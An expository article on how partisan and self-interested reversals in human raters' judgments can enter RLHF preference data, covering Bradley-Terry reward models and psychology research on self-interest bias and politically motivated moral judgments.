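# Learning from human judgments that reverse depending on who benefits

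## How feedback becomes a training signal, and what a reversal is

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Some of those judgments depend on who benefits. In these cases, a person excuses a breach of a rule when it helps her own side but condemns the same breach when it helps the other side.

Suppose a woman who rates responses for a living supports one of the two parties in her town, where an election rule bans leafleting on polling day. She reads a question about volunteers from her own party who handed out leaflets anyway, and she prefers an answer that calls the breach trivial to one that calls it serious. Later she sees the same question about the other party's volunteers, with the same two answers, and picks "serious". The training data includes both choices but not which party she supports, so her party allegiance is an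 example of what researchers call hidden context.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method for turning human feedback into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. An evaluator (also called a rater or annotator) reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one she prefers. Developers record the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. They then fit a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. The scores should predict which responses evaluators would prefer, including among responses that no evaluator has read.

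To get from scores to predictions, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, it is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Under this formula, the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by 1 point, about 88% when it leads by 2, and about 95% when it leads by 3. The formula can also be used to estimate the lead from evaluators' choices. If three in four evaluators prefer A, the estimated lead is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Because only the lead matters, adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, stresses that comparisons can reveal differences in score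 but never absolute values.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded marks as probable as possible. Training does this by reducing the total penalty across all records. The penalty for each record is ln(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred response is ahead by 2 points, and about 2.13 if it is behind by 2.

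Next, the language model writes responses and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while penalising the language model for drifting too far from the model that the developers started with. In the idealised version, a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If "trivial" scores half a point higher than "serious", training multiplies the odds of "trivial" over "serious" by about 1.6 when β is 1, and by about 148 when β is 10. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the finished system. Direct preference optimisation, a common variant, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, but as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*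 (2026) explains, it starts from the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

This procedure treats evaluators as interchangeable and their conflicting judgments as noisy readings of one underlying truth. That works well enough on tasks where people mostly agree. It fits the leaflet case badly, because one person made both conflicting marks and meant each of them. Developers now also train models on other signals, such as tasks with checkable answers. But human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Loyalties are likely to affect people's judgments in these areas.

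### What counts as a reversal

The beneficiary is the person or group that gains from the conduct or response being judged. In the leaflet case, it is the volunteers' party. A matched pair is two versions of a case that differ only in who appears in them. A reversal occurs when an evaluator accepts in one version of a matched pair what she rejects in the other. Many experiments use rating scales, on which an evaluator may only soften from "very wrong" to "somewhat wrong" when her own side gains. That shift may well have the same cause as a reversal, but it is not one, because she still judges the conduct wrong in both versions.

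Matched pairs are hard to build. The wording has to stay fixed, because wording alone can change a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rephrased request for essentially the same thing. The feature that changes must also make no moral difference, and people consider some features morally relevant. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked 238 students which facts about a victim should count in deciding whether to harm someone for a greater good. For both race and nationality, 87% said the fact should not count, but only 38% said this of age. By these students' standards, changing the victim's nationality would produce a matched pair, but swapping a child for a pensioner would not.

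Ordinary disagreement between people can produce the same totals as reversals. Suppose half the evaluators think leafleting on polling day is trivial whichever party does it, and the other half think it is serious whichever party does it. Each version of the question gets an even split. Now suppose the evaluators are divided equally between the two parties, and each one excuses their own party and condemns the other. Each version still gets an even split, so the reward model receives the same data. Telling the two situations apart requires either the same person's answers to both versions or some knowledge of which side each evaluator is on.

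Evaluators also contradict themselves at random. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and 4 to faults such as careless reading. The remaining one looked like a genuine attitude still forming. Random error of this sort should not depend on who benefits, so over many cases it should hurt the evaluator's own side about as often as it helps, whereas reversals like the one in the leaflet example tend to favor one side.

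Judgments also change over time. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each dilemma was about sacrificing one person to save five. On average, 14% of the judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with a range from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Few of these seem to be considered changes of mind, since people who reported rethinking a dilemma, alone or in conversation, accounted for about a fifth of them. The researchers also changed the characters' names between sessions, keeping gender and ethnicity constant, to make the stories harder to recognise. Their result is therefore a useful baseline for experiments that show someone one version this week and the other the next, where about one judgment in seven may flip even when the person has no stake in either party.

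### Three readings of a reversal

If none of this explains the leaflet case and the reversal is real, the evaluator may be biased by her own standard, because she believes the party should not matter but let it affect her judgment. She may instead believe the facts differ between the two parties, for instance that her own volunteers misread the rule while the others flouted it, and so be applying one principle to what she takes to be two different situations. Or she may be partial and stand by it, because she thinks people owe their own side more leniency than they owe strangers, a view some philosophers defend.

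The survey by Uhlmann and colleagues suggests that bias and endorsed partiality are both possible, even within one group of people. The students who firmly ruled out race and nationality split almost evenly on social distance (how close the victim is to the person judging), with 54% thinking it should count. So a student who goes easier on harm to foreigners is probably breaking her own rule, while one who goes easier on a friend may not be.

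The choices alone cannot show which reading is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that, in general, many different combinations of what a person wants and how well she pursues it predict exactly the same behaviour. Picking the simplest combination doesn't help, because some absurd ones (say, that she wants precisely whatever she happens to do) are about as simple as any. In the leaflet case, "she wants even-handed rules and slipped" fits both marks, and so does "she wants her party to win and did not slip". To choose between them, a developer needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which the paper calls a normative assumption.

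False beliefs can also make people's preferences hard to infer from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an algorithm that infers what people want while allowing for false beliefs and systematic biases. An algorithm that instead treats every odd choice as random error can wrongly infer that a person dislikes an option she avoids because of a bias.

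What training should do with the data depends on which reading is right. If the evaluator is biased by her own standard, at least one of her two marks is an error, and a developer can fairly correct or drop it once he works out which one. If her marks reflect different factual beliefs, the remedy is to state whether the volunteers knew the rule and ask her again. If she endorses her partiality, neither mark is an error, and the developer has to decide whose loyalties the model should act on. The answer could reasonably differ between a personal assistant and a system that answers questions for voters of both parties. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar argument about inconsistency in general. They would exclude or downweight answers with no opinion behind them and keep genuine preferences as a training signal, and they doubt that a single, more elaborate noise model could do both. In practice,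 all three readings may partly apply to the same evaluator.

### Separate and joint evaluation

Much of the evidence on which reading applies comes from comparing separate evaluation, where each person judges one version, with joint evaluation, where each person judges both. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews the decision-making research that this distinction comes from. The "preference reversals" in its title are changes in ranking between the two modes, not reversals as defined above. In one of its examples, people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One option gave them $600 and the neighbour $800; the other gave each of them $500. When people saw both options together, 75% found the unequal one more acceptable, but when they rated the options one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

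Hsee and colleagues explain such results by how easy a feature is to judge on its own. They describe a study in which people set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and the other with far more programs written. Grades are easy to judge in isolation, but it is hard to tell whether seventy programs is a lot until one sees that the other candidate has written ten. People who saw only one of the candidates offered more to the programmer with better grades ($32,700 against $26,800), while people who saw both offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200).

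Equal treatment is an extreme case of a feature that is hard to judge in isolation, because it exists only in the comparison between cases. RLHF combines joint and separate evaluation. The evaluator sees two responses side by side, but she sees the two beneficiaries one at a time, perhaps weeks apart, and may only ever see one of them. This makes it hard for her to notice a double standard, even though she is well placed to compare the responses.

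Showing people both versions gives them the chance to notice the difference. Uhlmann and colleagues used this to test whether people would openly defend treating the versions differently. They gave 38 students two versions of a dilemma in turn, with the apparent races of the people involved swapped. Students who thought race ought to count should have answered the two versions differently, but the two sets of answers correlated at .98, and every student wrote that race should play no part. This is good evidence, though from a small sample, of bias rather than endorsed partiality. Liberal students' first answers still depended on which version they saw first, and their second answers followed their first, so the bias was visible only in a comparison between students. Strictly, this design falls between the two modes, because people who judge the versions in sequence may remember the earlier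 one.

In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and later judged them again. In the first round, 62% of the paired answers differed. In the second, people who saw the cases on separate screens reduced their inconsistency by 23% on average, and people who saw each pair on one screen reduced it by 38%. A further group, who also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether these were consistent, reduced it by 48%, but the difference from 38% was not statistically significant. Across all the groups, 30% of the inconsistencies did not change, including some that people had acknowledged. Some of those people may have been standing by a distinction that the researchers did not accept.

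The joint answer is not necessarily the true one. Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* summarises an experiment in which participants played employers and earned money according to how well their chosen worker performed. Employers who saw one candidate at a time favoured men over equally qualified women for a maths task, while those who saw a man and a woman together showed no gender gap and chose the better performer. They may have caught their own bias, but a second candidate also brings new information, and the summary suggests that employers may have updated their beliefs about what women can do. A judgment that changes under joint evaluation is therefore also compatible with the factual-beliefs reading.

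Joint evaluation can also lead people to drop distinctions they have reason to keep. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, paired two trolley problems. In one, a switch diverts a runaway train from five people onto one bystander. In the other, a switch drops a man into the train's path to stop it. When judging the cases separately, most people accept the diversion and reject the drop, which matches a long-standing philosophical principle that intended harm is worse than harm that is only foreseen. When judging them together, people tended to abandon that principle. Some moved towards accepting both actions and others towards rejecting both, so individuals became more consistent, though disagreement between them may have grown. *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* concludes that neither mode of evaluation is reliable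 in itself, and that the choice should depend on the purpose, such as preventing discrimination or serving consumers.

Asking evaluators whether they have been consistent is a weaker check. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with British samples in which people spotted inconsistency in others more readily than in themselves. A better test is to assign people at random to one version and compare the groups' first answers, which shows whether the beneficiary makes a difference. The experimenter can then show each person the other version and see whether those who judged the two differently will acknowledge it.

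## Judging a cheat whose cheating benefits the judge

The simplest case to study is one where the evaluator benefits. Researchers let some people gain from a stranger's misconduct, give others no gain, and compare how harshly the two groups judge the stranger. The idea grew out of studies of people's own conduct. In the 1990s the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues had people assign a pleasant task and a dull one to themselves and someone else. Those who flipped a coin to decide still ended up with the pleasant task more than half the time. Later researchers asked whether people are as forgiving of someone else's cheating when they profit from it, and they call such leniency self-interest bias.

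### Real gains

*Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others’ Actions* (Bocian and Wojciszke, 2014) reports three experiments. The first took place in a university library, with students who owed fines for overdue books. At random, the librarian either collected the fine, as the rules required, or waived it. A few minutes later, an assistant approached each student with what looked like a survey about university services, which included questions about how honest, fair and proper the staff were. Students who had paid rated the librarian 5.30 out of 7 on average, while those whose fine she had waived rated her 6.22, even though she had broken the rules for them. The gap is large, about one standard deviation, but only 40 students took part.

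The library experiment also changed two things at once, because the librarian who saved students money broke a rule and the one who cost them money kept it. It shows that the gain outweighed the breach, but not how the same breach looks to someone with nothing to gain. Two laboratory experiments come closer to showing that. *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020) describes one in which participants caught a partner cheating and judged it less harshly if they stood to win an iPod. The correlations between having a stake and judging leniently were .39 and .26 in the two experiments, each based on 40 people. These correspond to d values (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of about 0.85 and 0.54. With so few people, the smaller result is compatible with no effect.

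People might judge a cheat less harshly when they profit from the cheating because the profit puts them in a good mood, which makes everything look better, or because it makes them like the cheat. Bocian and Wojciszke measured both, and found that liking accounted statistically for the whole effect and mood for none of it. People who watched someone cheat felt worse afterwards whether or not they gained. This analysis alone doesn't show that liking causes the leniency, since people may also like someone because they have judged her to be decent. But in the last experiment the researchers made some participants dislike the partner beforehand, and the bias disappeared in that group. In a later set of studies, *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments*, Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek (2024) found a smaller bias towards cheats who were also hypocrites.

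*When Dishonesty Leads to Trust* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2016) reports a larger experiment that varied the cheating and the gain separately. In it, 113 students watched a partner, really an actor, solve ten sums on camera. After four sums, the actor either carried on honestly or used her phone's calculator. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for her and the student watching. Students rated an honest partner's morality at about 6.7 out of 7 whether or not they gained. They rated a cheating partner's at 4.34 on average when only she gained and 5.70 when they gained too, a difference of 0.79 standard deviations.

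The students also acted on these judgments. They could give the cheat any part of 10 Polish zlotys, which the experimenter would triple before the cheat decided how much to return. They gave her an average of 5.52 zlotys if she had cheated only for herself, and 7.54 if they had shared in the proceeds.

Some of this effect may have an innocent explanation. The partner knew that the student was watching, so a student who shared in the winnings could have taken the cheating as a favour. A cheat who helps others may also be a better person than one who helps only herself. Bocian and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest asking participants about the cheat's motives. If it is right, part of the effect comes from different factual beliefs about those motives.

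These results also show shifts in severity more than reversals. No participant judged both versions, so we can't tell how many individuals would have reversed their judgment. The students who gained still rated the cheat well below an honest partner. In preference data, however, a shift of this size could change which response wins. When an evaluator has to choose between an answer that calls some conduct "a serious breach" and one that calls it "a minor lapse", a small change in how severely she judges the conduct can change her choice.

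### Imagined gains

People do not seem to expect this of themselves. In a companion study, Bocian and Wojciszke (2014) described the library scene to 44 other students and asked them to fill in the survey as they thought they would have done. These students predicted a rating of 5.07 for the librarian who waived the fine and 6.11 for the one who collected it, the reverse of the real order. They also predicted liking the rule-breaker slightly less. The researchers' explanation is that people imagining a scene leave out the feelings they would have in it. The comparison is weaker because the researchers reused the ratings from the original experiment instead of randomly assigning students to live the scene or imagine it. Still, both groups came from the same library at about the same time, and small differences between them would not easily explain a complete reversal.

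In an experiment from the same paper, 64 students read stories about a promotion, a place on a course, a free flat and an internship, each of which went either to the best-qualified candidate or to someone else. Half of them imagined themselves as the person affected, and the other half read about a character called Adam or Tom. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated decisions that followed merit 0.61 on average and decisions that ignored it −1.14. Unfair decisions got milder ratings when they helped the central person (−0.72) than when they hurt that person (−1.56), but whether that person was the reader or a named character made no detectable difference. Readers may simply have minded unfairness more when the story had a visible victim.

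In *Bad Methods Drive out Good*, Wojciszke and Bocian (2018) then asked 127 students to imagine taking part in the calculator experiment. The students rated an imagined partner who cheated as much less moral, but imagining that they shared in the money made no detectable difference. Wojciszke and Bocian conclude that researchers cannot learn how people respond to real situations from imagined ones.

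That is too strong, given later evidence. Three of the studies by Lu, Miazek and Bocian described below used written stories, and in all three, people judged a wrongdoer more leniently when they imagined gaining from the wrong. The effects ranged from 0.25 to 0.39 standard deviations, about a third to a half of the 0.79 found with real money. The materials and samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but imagined stakes seem to understate the bias.

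Much of the preference data used to train AI comes from people rating answers to questions in which they have no personal stake, so it should contain less of this self-interested bias. But a developer who finds raters even-handed on invented cases has learned little about how they will judge when they have something to gain, as users do when they rate answers about their own disputes.

The predictions also bear on whether people would stand by their leniency. The students who imagined the library scene sided with the rule, which suggests that they would regard favouring the generous librarian as a mistake. This is only indirect evidence of bias by their own standard, because nobody showed the students who actually benefited how they had judged and asked whether they endorsed it.

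### Teaching people about the bias

If people don't notice the bias, telling them about it might help. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested this in the first of five preregistered studies in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*. American participants recruited online received £0.90 and could earn a bonus of up to £1. They joined a chat room with bots presented as other participants and spent a minute typing tongue-twisters. The researchers then told each participant that their error rate was 23.4% and another participant's was 12.1%. A third person, the "decider", would split the penalties.

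In one condition the decider took £0.25 from the participant and £0.75 from the other player, who had made fewer mistakes. In the other condition the decider reversed the amounts. The researchers call the first decision unjust and the second just. Before learning the decision, half of the participants read a short text that explained self-interest bias and advised them to judge people by whether they follow norms such as fairness. All participants then rated the decider from 1 to 7 on five traits, such as honesty and trustworthiness.

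Without the lesson, participants rated the unjust decider who had saved them money at 4.35 and the just decider who had cost them money at 3.88. With the lesson, they rated the unjust decider at 4.06 and the just one at 4.32, a difference that could be chance. The lesson changed the gap significantly (p = .002), and Lu and colleagues conclude that education eliminated the bias. The abstract gives the sample as 668, but this looks like a typo for the 688 in the text, since 784 recruits minus 96 exclusions leaves 688 and the tests' degrees of freedom match that number.

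The experiment's design does not fully support this conclusion. As in the library, decisions that helped the participant were always unjust, and decisions that helped someone else were always just. Suppose that people give a just decider j extra points for being just, and give a decider who helps them s extra points for helping. The experiment measures only s − j, which was 0.47 without the lesson and −0.26 with it. The lesson may have reduced s, as removing the bias would, or it may have left s unchanged and raised j by reminding people that fairness matters. In any case, an impartial judge would rate the just decider higher, rather than rating both equally.

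The penalties also make the results harder to interpret. Splitting the total loss in proportion to mistakes would have cost the participant about £0.66, so the "just" decision was somewhat harsh. In the second study, which used the same task, participants who gained from the unjust decision rated it as fairer than the other participants rated the just decision, and some of them may have sincerely thought it was fairer.

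To separate s from j, the researchers would also need a decider who is unjust in the other player's favour. Study 5 does something close to this. Its 641 participants read stories about wrongdoing, such as cheating in an exam or taking bribes, and only the participant's own interest varied, so the two versions are much closer to a matched pair. Half of the participants first received the same lesson as in Study 1, and over 95% of them answered each of two questions about it correctly. Participants still showed the bias, rating the wrongdoer at 3.04 when they themselves stood to gain and 2.67 when they did not, and the lesson did not detectably reduce the gap.

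Lu and colleagues think the missing just decision is the most likely reason the two studies' results differ. But the null result in Study 5 is weak evidence, because with a bias as small as the one it found, a study of this size had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a lesson that removed the bias completely. Study 5 also replaced a real bonus with imagined stories. The lesson could still work, but Study 1 does not show that it does.

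### Making people justify their judgments

The other remedy was accountability, meaning that people expect to explain their judgments to someone. It failed to correct for self-interest in every version Lu and colleagues tried. They had reason to expect it to work, because in earlier experiments by the same research group, expecting to justify a judgment stopped people from rating those they liked as more moral, while deliberately trying to ignore their liking did not.

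| Study | People | Who expected to justify their judgments | Average rating with a gain | Average rating without a gain | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 967 | Half, in writing | 4.33 | 4.13 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 644 | Half, in a recorded interview | 3.10 | 2.73 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 628 | Everyone, half of them by appeal to norms of justice | 3.36 | 2.97 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 641 | Two groups out of three, in a recorded interview | 3.04 | 2.67 | 0.29 |

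Study 2 reused the bonus task, so its figures compare an unjust decider with a just one. The other three studies compare the same wrongdoing with and without a gain. In Study 5, one accountable group expected to have to explain how they had reached their judgments, and the other expected to have to defend their accuracy. Neither requirement changed the bias, and combining them with the lesson did not reduce it either.

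Study 4 is the most telling of these studies because the bias appeared even though every participant had heard that an interview was coming. Comparisons with the control groups are less clear-cut. In Study 3, the control group also leaned towards expecting to have to explain itself, averaging 4.61 on a scale where 4 meant "not sure". The accountable group averaged 5.50.

Lu and colleagues suggest that people who must defend a judgment look for reasons that support it, and can do so freely when they are unaware of their bias. They also note that online participants are anonymous and that judging badly did not affect their pay. A supervisor who reads the explanations and can send work back might have more effect, but these studies did not test that.

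### Haste and character

Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, tested whether people judge more selfishly when they are rushed or distracted. In six preregistered studies with 1,680 people, they put some under time pressure and gave others a second task to do at the same time. The bias appeared reliably, but neither condition consistently made it stronger. Letting raters work more slowly may improve their ratings in other ways, but these results give no reason to expect it to correct this bias.

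People differ in how strongly they show the bias. *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments* (Bocian and Miazek, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,473 people judged an unfair decision about money that benefited either themselves or another person. Greedier and more self-interested people showed more bias, and people who cared more about others' interests showed less. Surprisingly, the bias was also stronger in people who scored high on "Moral Self", one of two measures of moral identity. So a developer who recruits raters for how much they care about being moral could end up with more of the bias.

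People also show this bias when judging AI systems. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, ran three experiments in which 1,880 people judged financial decisions by a human or an AI. People rated an unfair decider as more moral and fairer when the decision benefited them, but the effect was weaker for the AI, partly because they liked it less and attributed less of a mind to it. Judging how an AI divided money is a fairly different task from comparing two written answers. If liking drives the effect, the bias might be stronger for an assistant that users have grown fond of.

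### Instructing and paying raters

None of these experiments tested pay or instructions for people who rate AI responses, so any advice is tentative. The best-supported step is to keep raters away from cases in which they stand to gain, since no remedy has reliably worked when they do. A rater's earnings should not depend on which response wins, and someone with money in a company should not rate answers about that company's conduct. These steps would address only material interests, and would not remove other biases such as loyalty to a political side.

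Bocian and colleagues' 2020 review cites evidence that paying people for accuracy reduces self-centred errors in social judgments. Such bonuses are harder to use for moral judgments because they require a correct answer to reward. The usual substitute would be agreement with other raters, but this would reward the bias if those raters share the same interest.

A lesson about self-interest takes little time and may help, so it is worth including in raters' instructions. A developer should test it on cases where the wrongdoing stays fixed and only the rater's gain changes, because otherwise raters who have become stricter in general could be mistaken for impartial ones. Asking raters to consider the other person's point of view is riskier. The review describes experiments in which this led people to call a smaller share fair for themselves but then take a larger one.

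Written explanations may still be worth collecting because they can reveal factual beliefs that the developer can check, such as a rater's belief that the librarian probably had permission to waive fines. But an explanation should not count as proof that the judgment was impartial. If a rater's stake is unavoidable, the developer can at least record it next to the rating, so that it is no longer hidden context.

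## Changing only the victim's name in a moral dilemma

People in the experiments above judged conduct that affected them, but judgments can also change when the judge has nothing at stake and only the victim differs. Uhlmann and colleagues tested this by changing the victims' names or nationality in dilemmas about sacrificing innocent people for a greater good. Each dilemma sets consequentialism against deontology. Consequentialism holds that an act is right if it brings about the best results, so it can permit killing one person to save many. Deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when the results would be better. The researchers suspected that people lean towards whichever view gives the answer that fits their politics.

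### The standard people set for themselves

Before running the experiments, the researchers used the survey described earlier to find out which differences between victims people consider irrelevant. In it, 87% of students said race was irrelevant, and as many said the same of nationality. If someone who considers race irrelevant then objects more to sacrificing a Black man than a white man, a researcher can call this bias without deciding what the right rule is.

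The 13% who said race should count may overstate how many people believe it. In the same survey, 8% of students said the victim's birthday should count. Few people can really think so, which suggests that some of the answers about race were careless too. The answers also showed no reliable link with politics, so liberals and conservatives seem to start from the same rule.

But the students who took the survey were not the people who later judged the dilemmas. Some of the students may have kept an embarrassing opinion to themselves. People also sometimes approve of their own biases. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found that people who had reasoned in a morally desirable but biased way often recognised this and still thought they had reasoned well. Those experiments were about factual beliefs rather than judgments of right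 and wrong, but they make it risky to assume that everyone who departs from impartiality would regret it.

### A trolley and a lifeboat

In the first experiment (Study 1a), 88 students read about someone who throws a large man into the path of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. Most participants reject the sacrifice in the usual version of this dilemma, which saves only five people, so the researchers raised the number to get more varied answers. For half of the students, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the people in the bus were members of the New York Philharmonic. For the other half, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story did not mention race, but the researchers expected the names to suggest it.

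The students rated how justified and how moral the sacrifice was. They also rated their agreement with three general statements, including one that we should never violate core principles such as not killing innocent people. The researchers combined the five answers into one score for consequentialism. Liberal students scored lower when Tyrone died than when Chip did, while the more conservative students scored about the same in both versions.

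The general statements name nobody, so a change in people's answers to them would mean that the victim's name had affected the principle they endorsed. However, the paper reports only the combined score, and the two questions about the particular case could have produced much of the difference.

This study also changed who was saved. Liberals may have objected more to killing a Black man, or they may have cared more about saving a mostly Black orchestra.

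The second experiment (Study 1b) is cleaner because it changed only the victim's name and kept the people saved the same. In this experiment, 96 students and 80 adults from a public area in Southern California read about an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone throws a man overboard. The man, named either Chip Ellsworth III or Tyrone Payton, is so badly injured that he would not survive anyway. Liberals were again less willing to accept Tyrone's death than Chip's, and the more conservative participants again showed no detectable difference. The estimated gap among liberals was about half as large as in the trolley study. The change of orchestra may have added to the gap in that study, but chance could also explain the difference between the two estimates.

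The researchers asked the 80 adults to guess the victim's race. Of those who read about Chip, 79% guessed he was white, and 64% of those who read about Tyrone guessed he was Black. The main result held among people who guessed as intended. When asked, 92% said they would not have answered differently if the man had been of another race. This is better evidence of bias by people's own standard than the survey provides, because these people had just judged the case themselves.

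Still, the name "Chip Ellsworth III" suggests wealth as well as race, and the survey had no question about whether a victim's wealth should count. Some of the liberals' willingness to sacrifice him could be a reaction to his apparent class.

Uhlmann and colleagues think the liberals' answers came from a strong aversion to anti-Black prejudice rather than from loyalty to their own group. They checked whether liberals had simply been better at noticing the victim's race, and found no sign of it. If their explanation is right, a developer who wants to predict which way a rater will lean needs to know her sympathies as well as the groups she belongs to.

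The average student in the trolley study was left of centre, so "conservative" in the results means conservative relative to the other participants. Some of these students may have been closer to moderates. The results therefore don't establish that conservatives are even-handed about race.

### Civilians killed in war

Study 3 used a subject the researchers expected conservatives to feel strongly about. Early in the Iraq War, 144 students read about a military attack whose planners knew it might kill innocent civilians but did not intend those deaths. In one version, American forces attacked Iraqi insurgents and killed Iraqi civilians. In the other, Iraqi insurgents attacked American forces and killed American civilians. Conservatives were more accepting of the attack that killed Iraqis, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

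Together with the first two studies, this suggests that people on both sides of politics can be biased. But it is much weaker evidence than the lifeboat study that people are biased by their own standards. The two versions differ in who died, who attacked and whose lives the attack was meant to protect, and the survey had asked only about the victims. Conservatives might have believed that American commanders took more care to avoid civilian deaths, or that they were fighting for a better cause. They could then accept one attack and reject the other while applying the same principle to both.

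Study 4 used the same stories but tried to change people's political feelings directly. The researchers had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or multicultural ones, such as "diversity" and "equal". When the victims were Iraqi, students who had seen the patriotic words were more accepting of the attack, averaging 4.17 out of 7 compared with 3.59 for the others. When the victims were American, the words made no reliable difference. Assigning the words at random helps because liberals and conservatives differ in many ways besides their politics. But psychologists have since had trouble repeating many effects of this kind, and this one only just reached the usual threshold for significance.

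### When the same people judge both versions

Perhaps the liberals in the trolley study saw nothing wrong with treating Chip and Tyrone differently. They might have thought, for example, that past injustice gives a Black man a stronger claim to protection. The researchers checked this in Study 2, described earlier, in which 38 students judged both trolley stories. The stories were on separate pages, their order varied between students, and the students were told not to turn back.

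Of the 38 students, 24 had identical scores for the two versions, and the other students' scores differed only slightly. The correlation of .98 between the two sets of answers does not by itself prove that they were the same, since it would also appear if everyone had rated Tyrone's version one point lower.

The effect of order shows up in the average scores for liberals, where zero is the average for the whole sample and a higher score means more acceptance of the sacrifice:

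| Version seen first | Score for Tyrone's death | Score for Chip's death |
|---|---|---|
| Tyrone | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Chip | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A researcher who ignored the order and averaged each column, giving both rows equal weight, would get −0.13 for Tyrone and −0.16 for Chip, and would conclude that the name made no difference. If she compared only the first answers, she would find a gap of 0.64 to Chip's disadvantage. The liberals treated the two men alike once they had read about both, but the first name they saw seems to have determined how strict they were with each.

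The instruction not to turn back may have contributed to this. A student who realised on the second page that she had been too strict on the first could be consistent only by being too strict again. In *Fallible but improvable*, people could judge both cases again, and they fully resolved 46% of their inconsistencies. That figure shows how often the two answers came to match, but not whether people settled on their first answer, their second or something in between.

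It is also unclear whether the students wanted to be fair or to look fair. One wrote that race is "unimportant in these matters unless you are a racist", and someone who feels that way has good reason not to give different answers on consecutive pages. Experiments on free speech have found a similar pattern. When people judge two cases that differ only in which side is speaking, they answer the first according to their politics and tend to give the same answer to the second.

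Crawford, Kay and Duke (2015), in *Speaking Out of Both Sides of Their Mouths*, had 410 people judge political scenarios and found that both liberals and conservatives favoured the people they sympathised with. The bias was smaller when each person judged both versions of a scenario, but it did not disappear. Some people also state their double standards openly. Eriksson, Simpson and Strimling, in *Political double standards in reliance on moral foundations*, replaced "someone" in a moral questionnaire with "liberals" or "conservatives". Americans tended to rate mistreatment of their own side as more relevant to their moral judgments, and misconduct by their own side as less relevant.

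Results for race may differ from those for politics because people are more ashamed of racial favouritism. If so, a developer who shows raters both versions of a dilemma will mostly see the double standards that raters are willing to defend. The ones that embarrass them may show up only when the developer compares raters who saw the versions in different orders.

### How strong the evidence is

Each study's central claim is that the effect of the version depended on people's politics or, in Study 4, on the words they had just read. The table gives the p-value for each claim, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no such dependence.

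| Study | People | What differed between the versions | Who judged them differently | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, trolley | 88 | Victim and people saved | Liberals | .03 |
| 1b, lifeboat | 176 | Victim | Liberals | .03 |
| 2, both trolley versions | 38 | Victim and people saved | Liberals, depending on order | .032 |
| 3, war | 144 | Victims, attackers and people protected | Conservatives | < .01 |
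| 4, war with word task | 92 | Victims, attackers and people protected | People shown patriotic words | .05 |

Five positive results out of five, with p-values this close to .05, are a reason for caution. If the true effects were exactly as large as the estimates, each study would have had roughly a 50% to 75% chance of reaching significance, and all five would have done so only about 7% of the time. The researchers may have been lucky, or they may have tried several analyses or left out studies that found no significant effect, as psychologists often did at the time. In either case, the true effects are probably smaller than the published ones.

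The analysis in Study 2 seems to have counted each student's two answers as if they came from different people. Its statistical test has 68 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how much independent information the test assumes, and 68 is the 76 responses minus the eight terms in the model. Since the second answer was nearly a copy of the first, it added almost no information about the effect of order. Counting 38 people instead would roughly halve the test statistic and raise the p-value from .032 to about .13, which is not significant.

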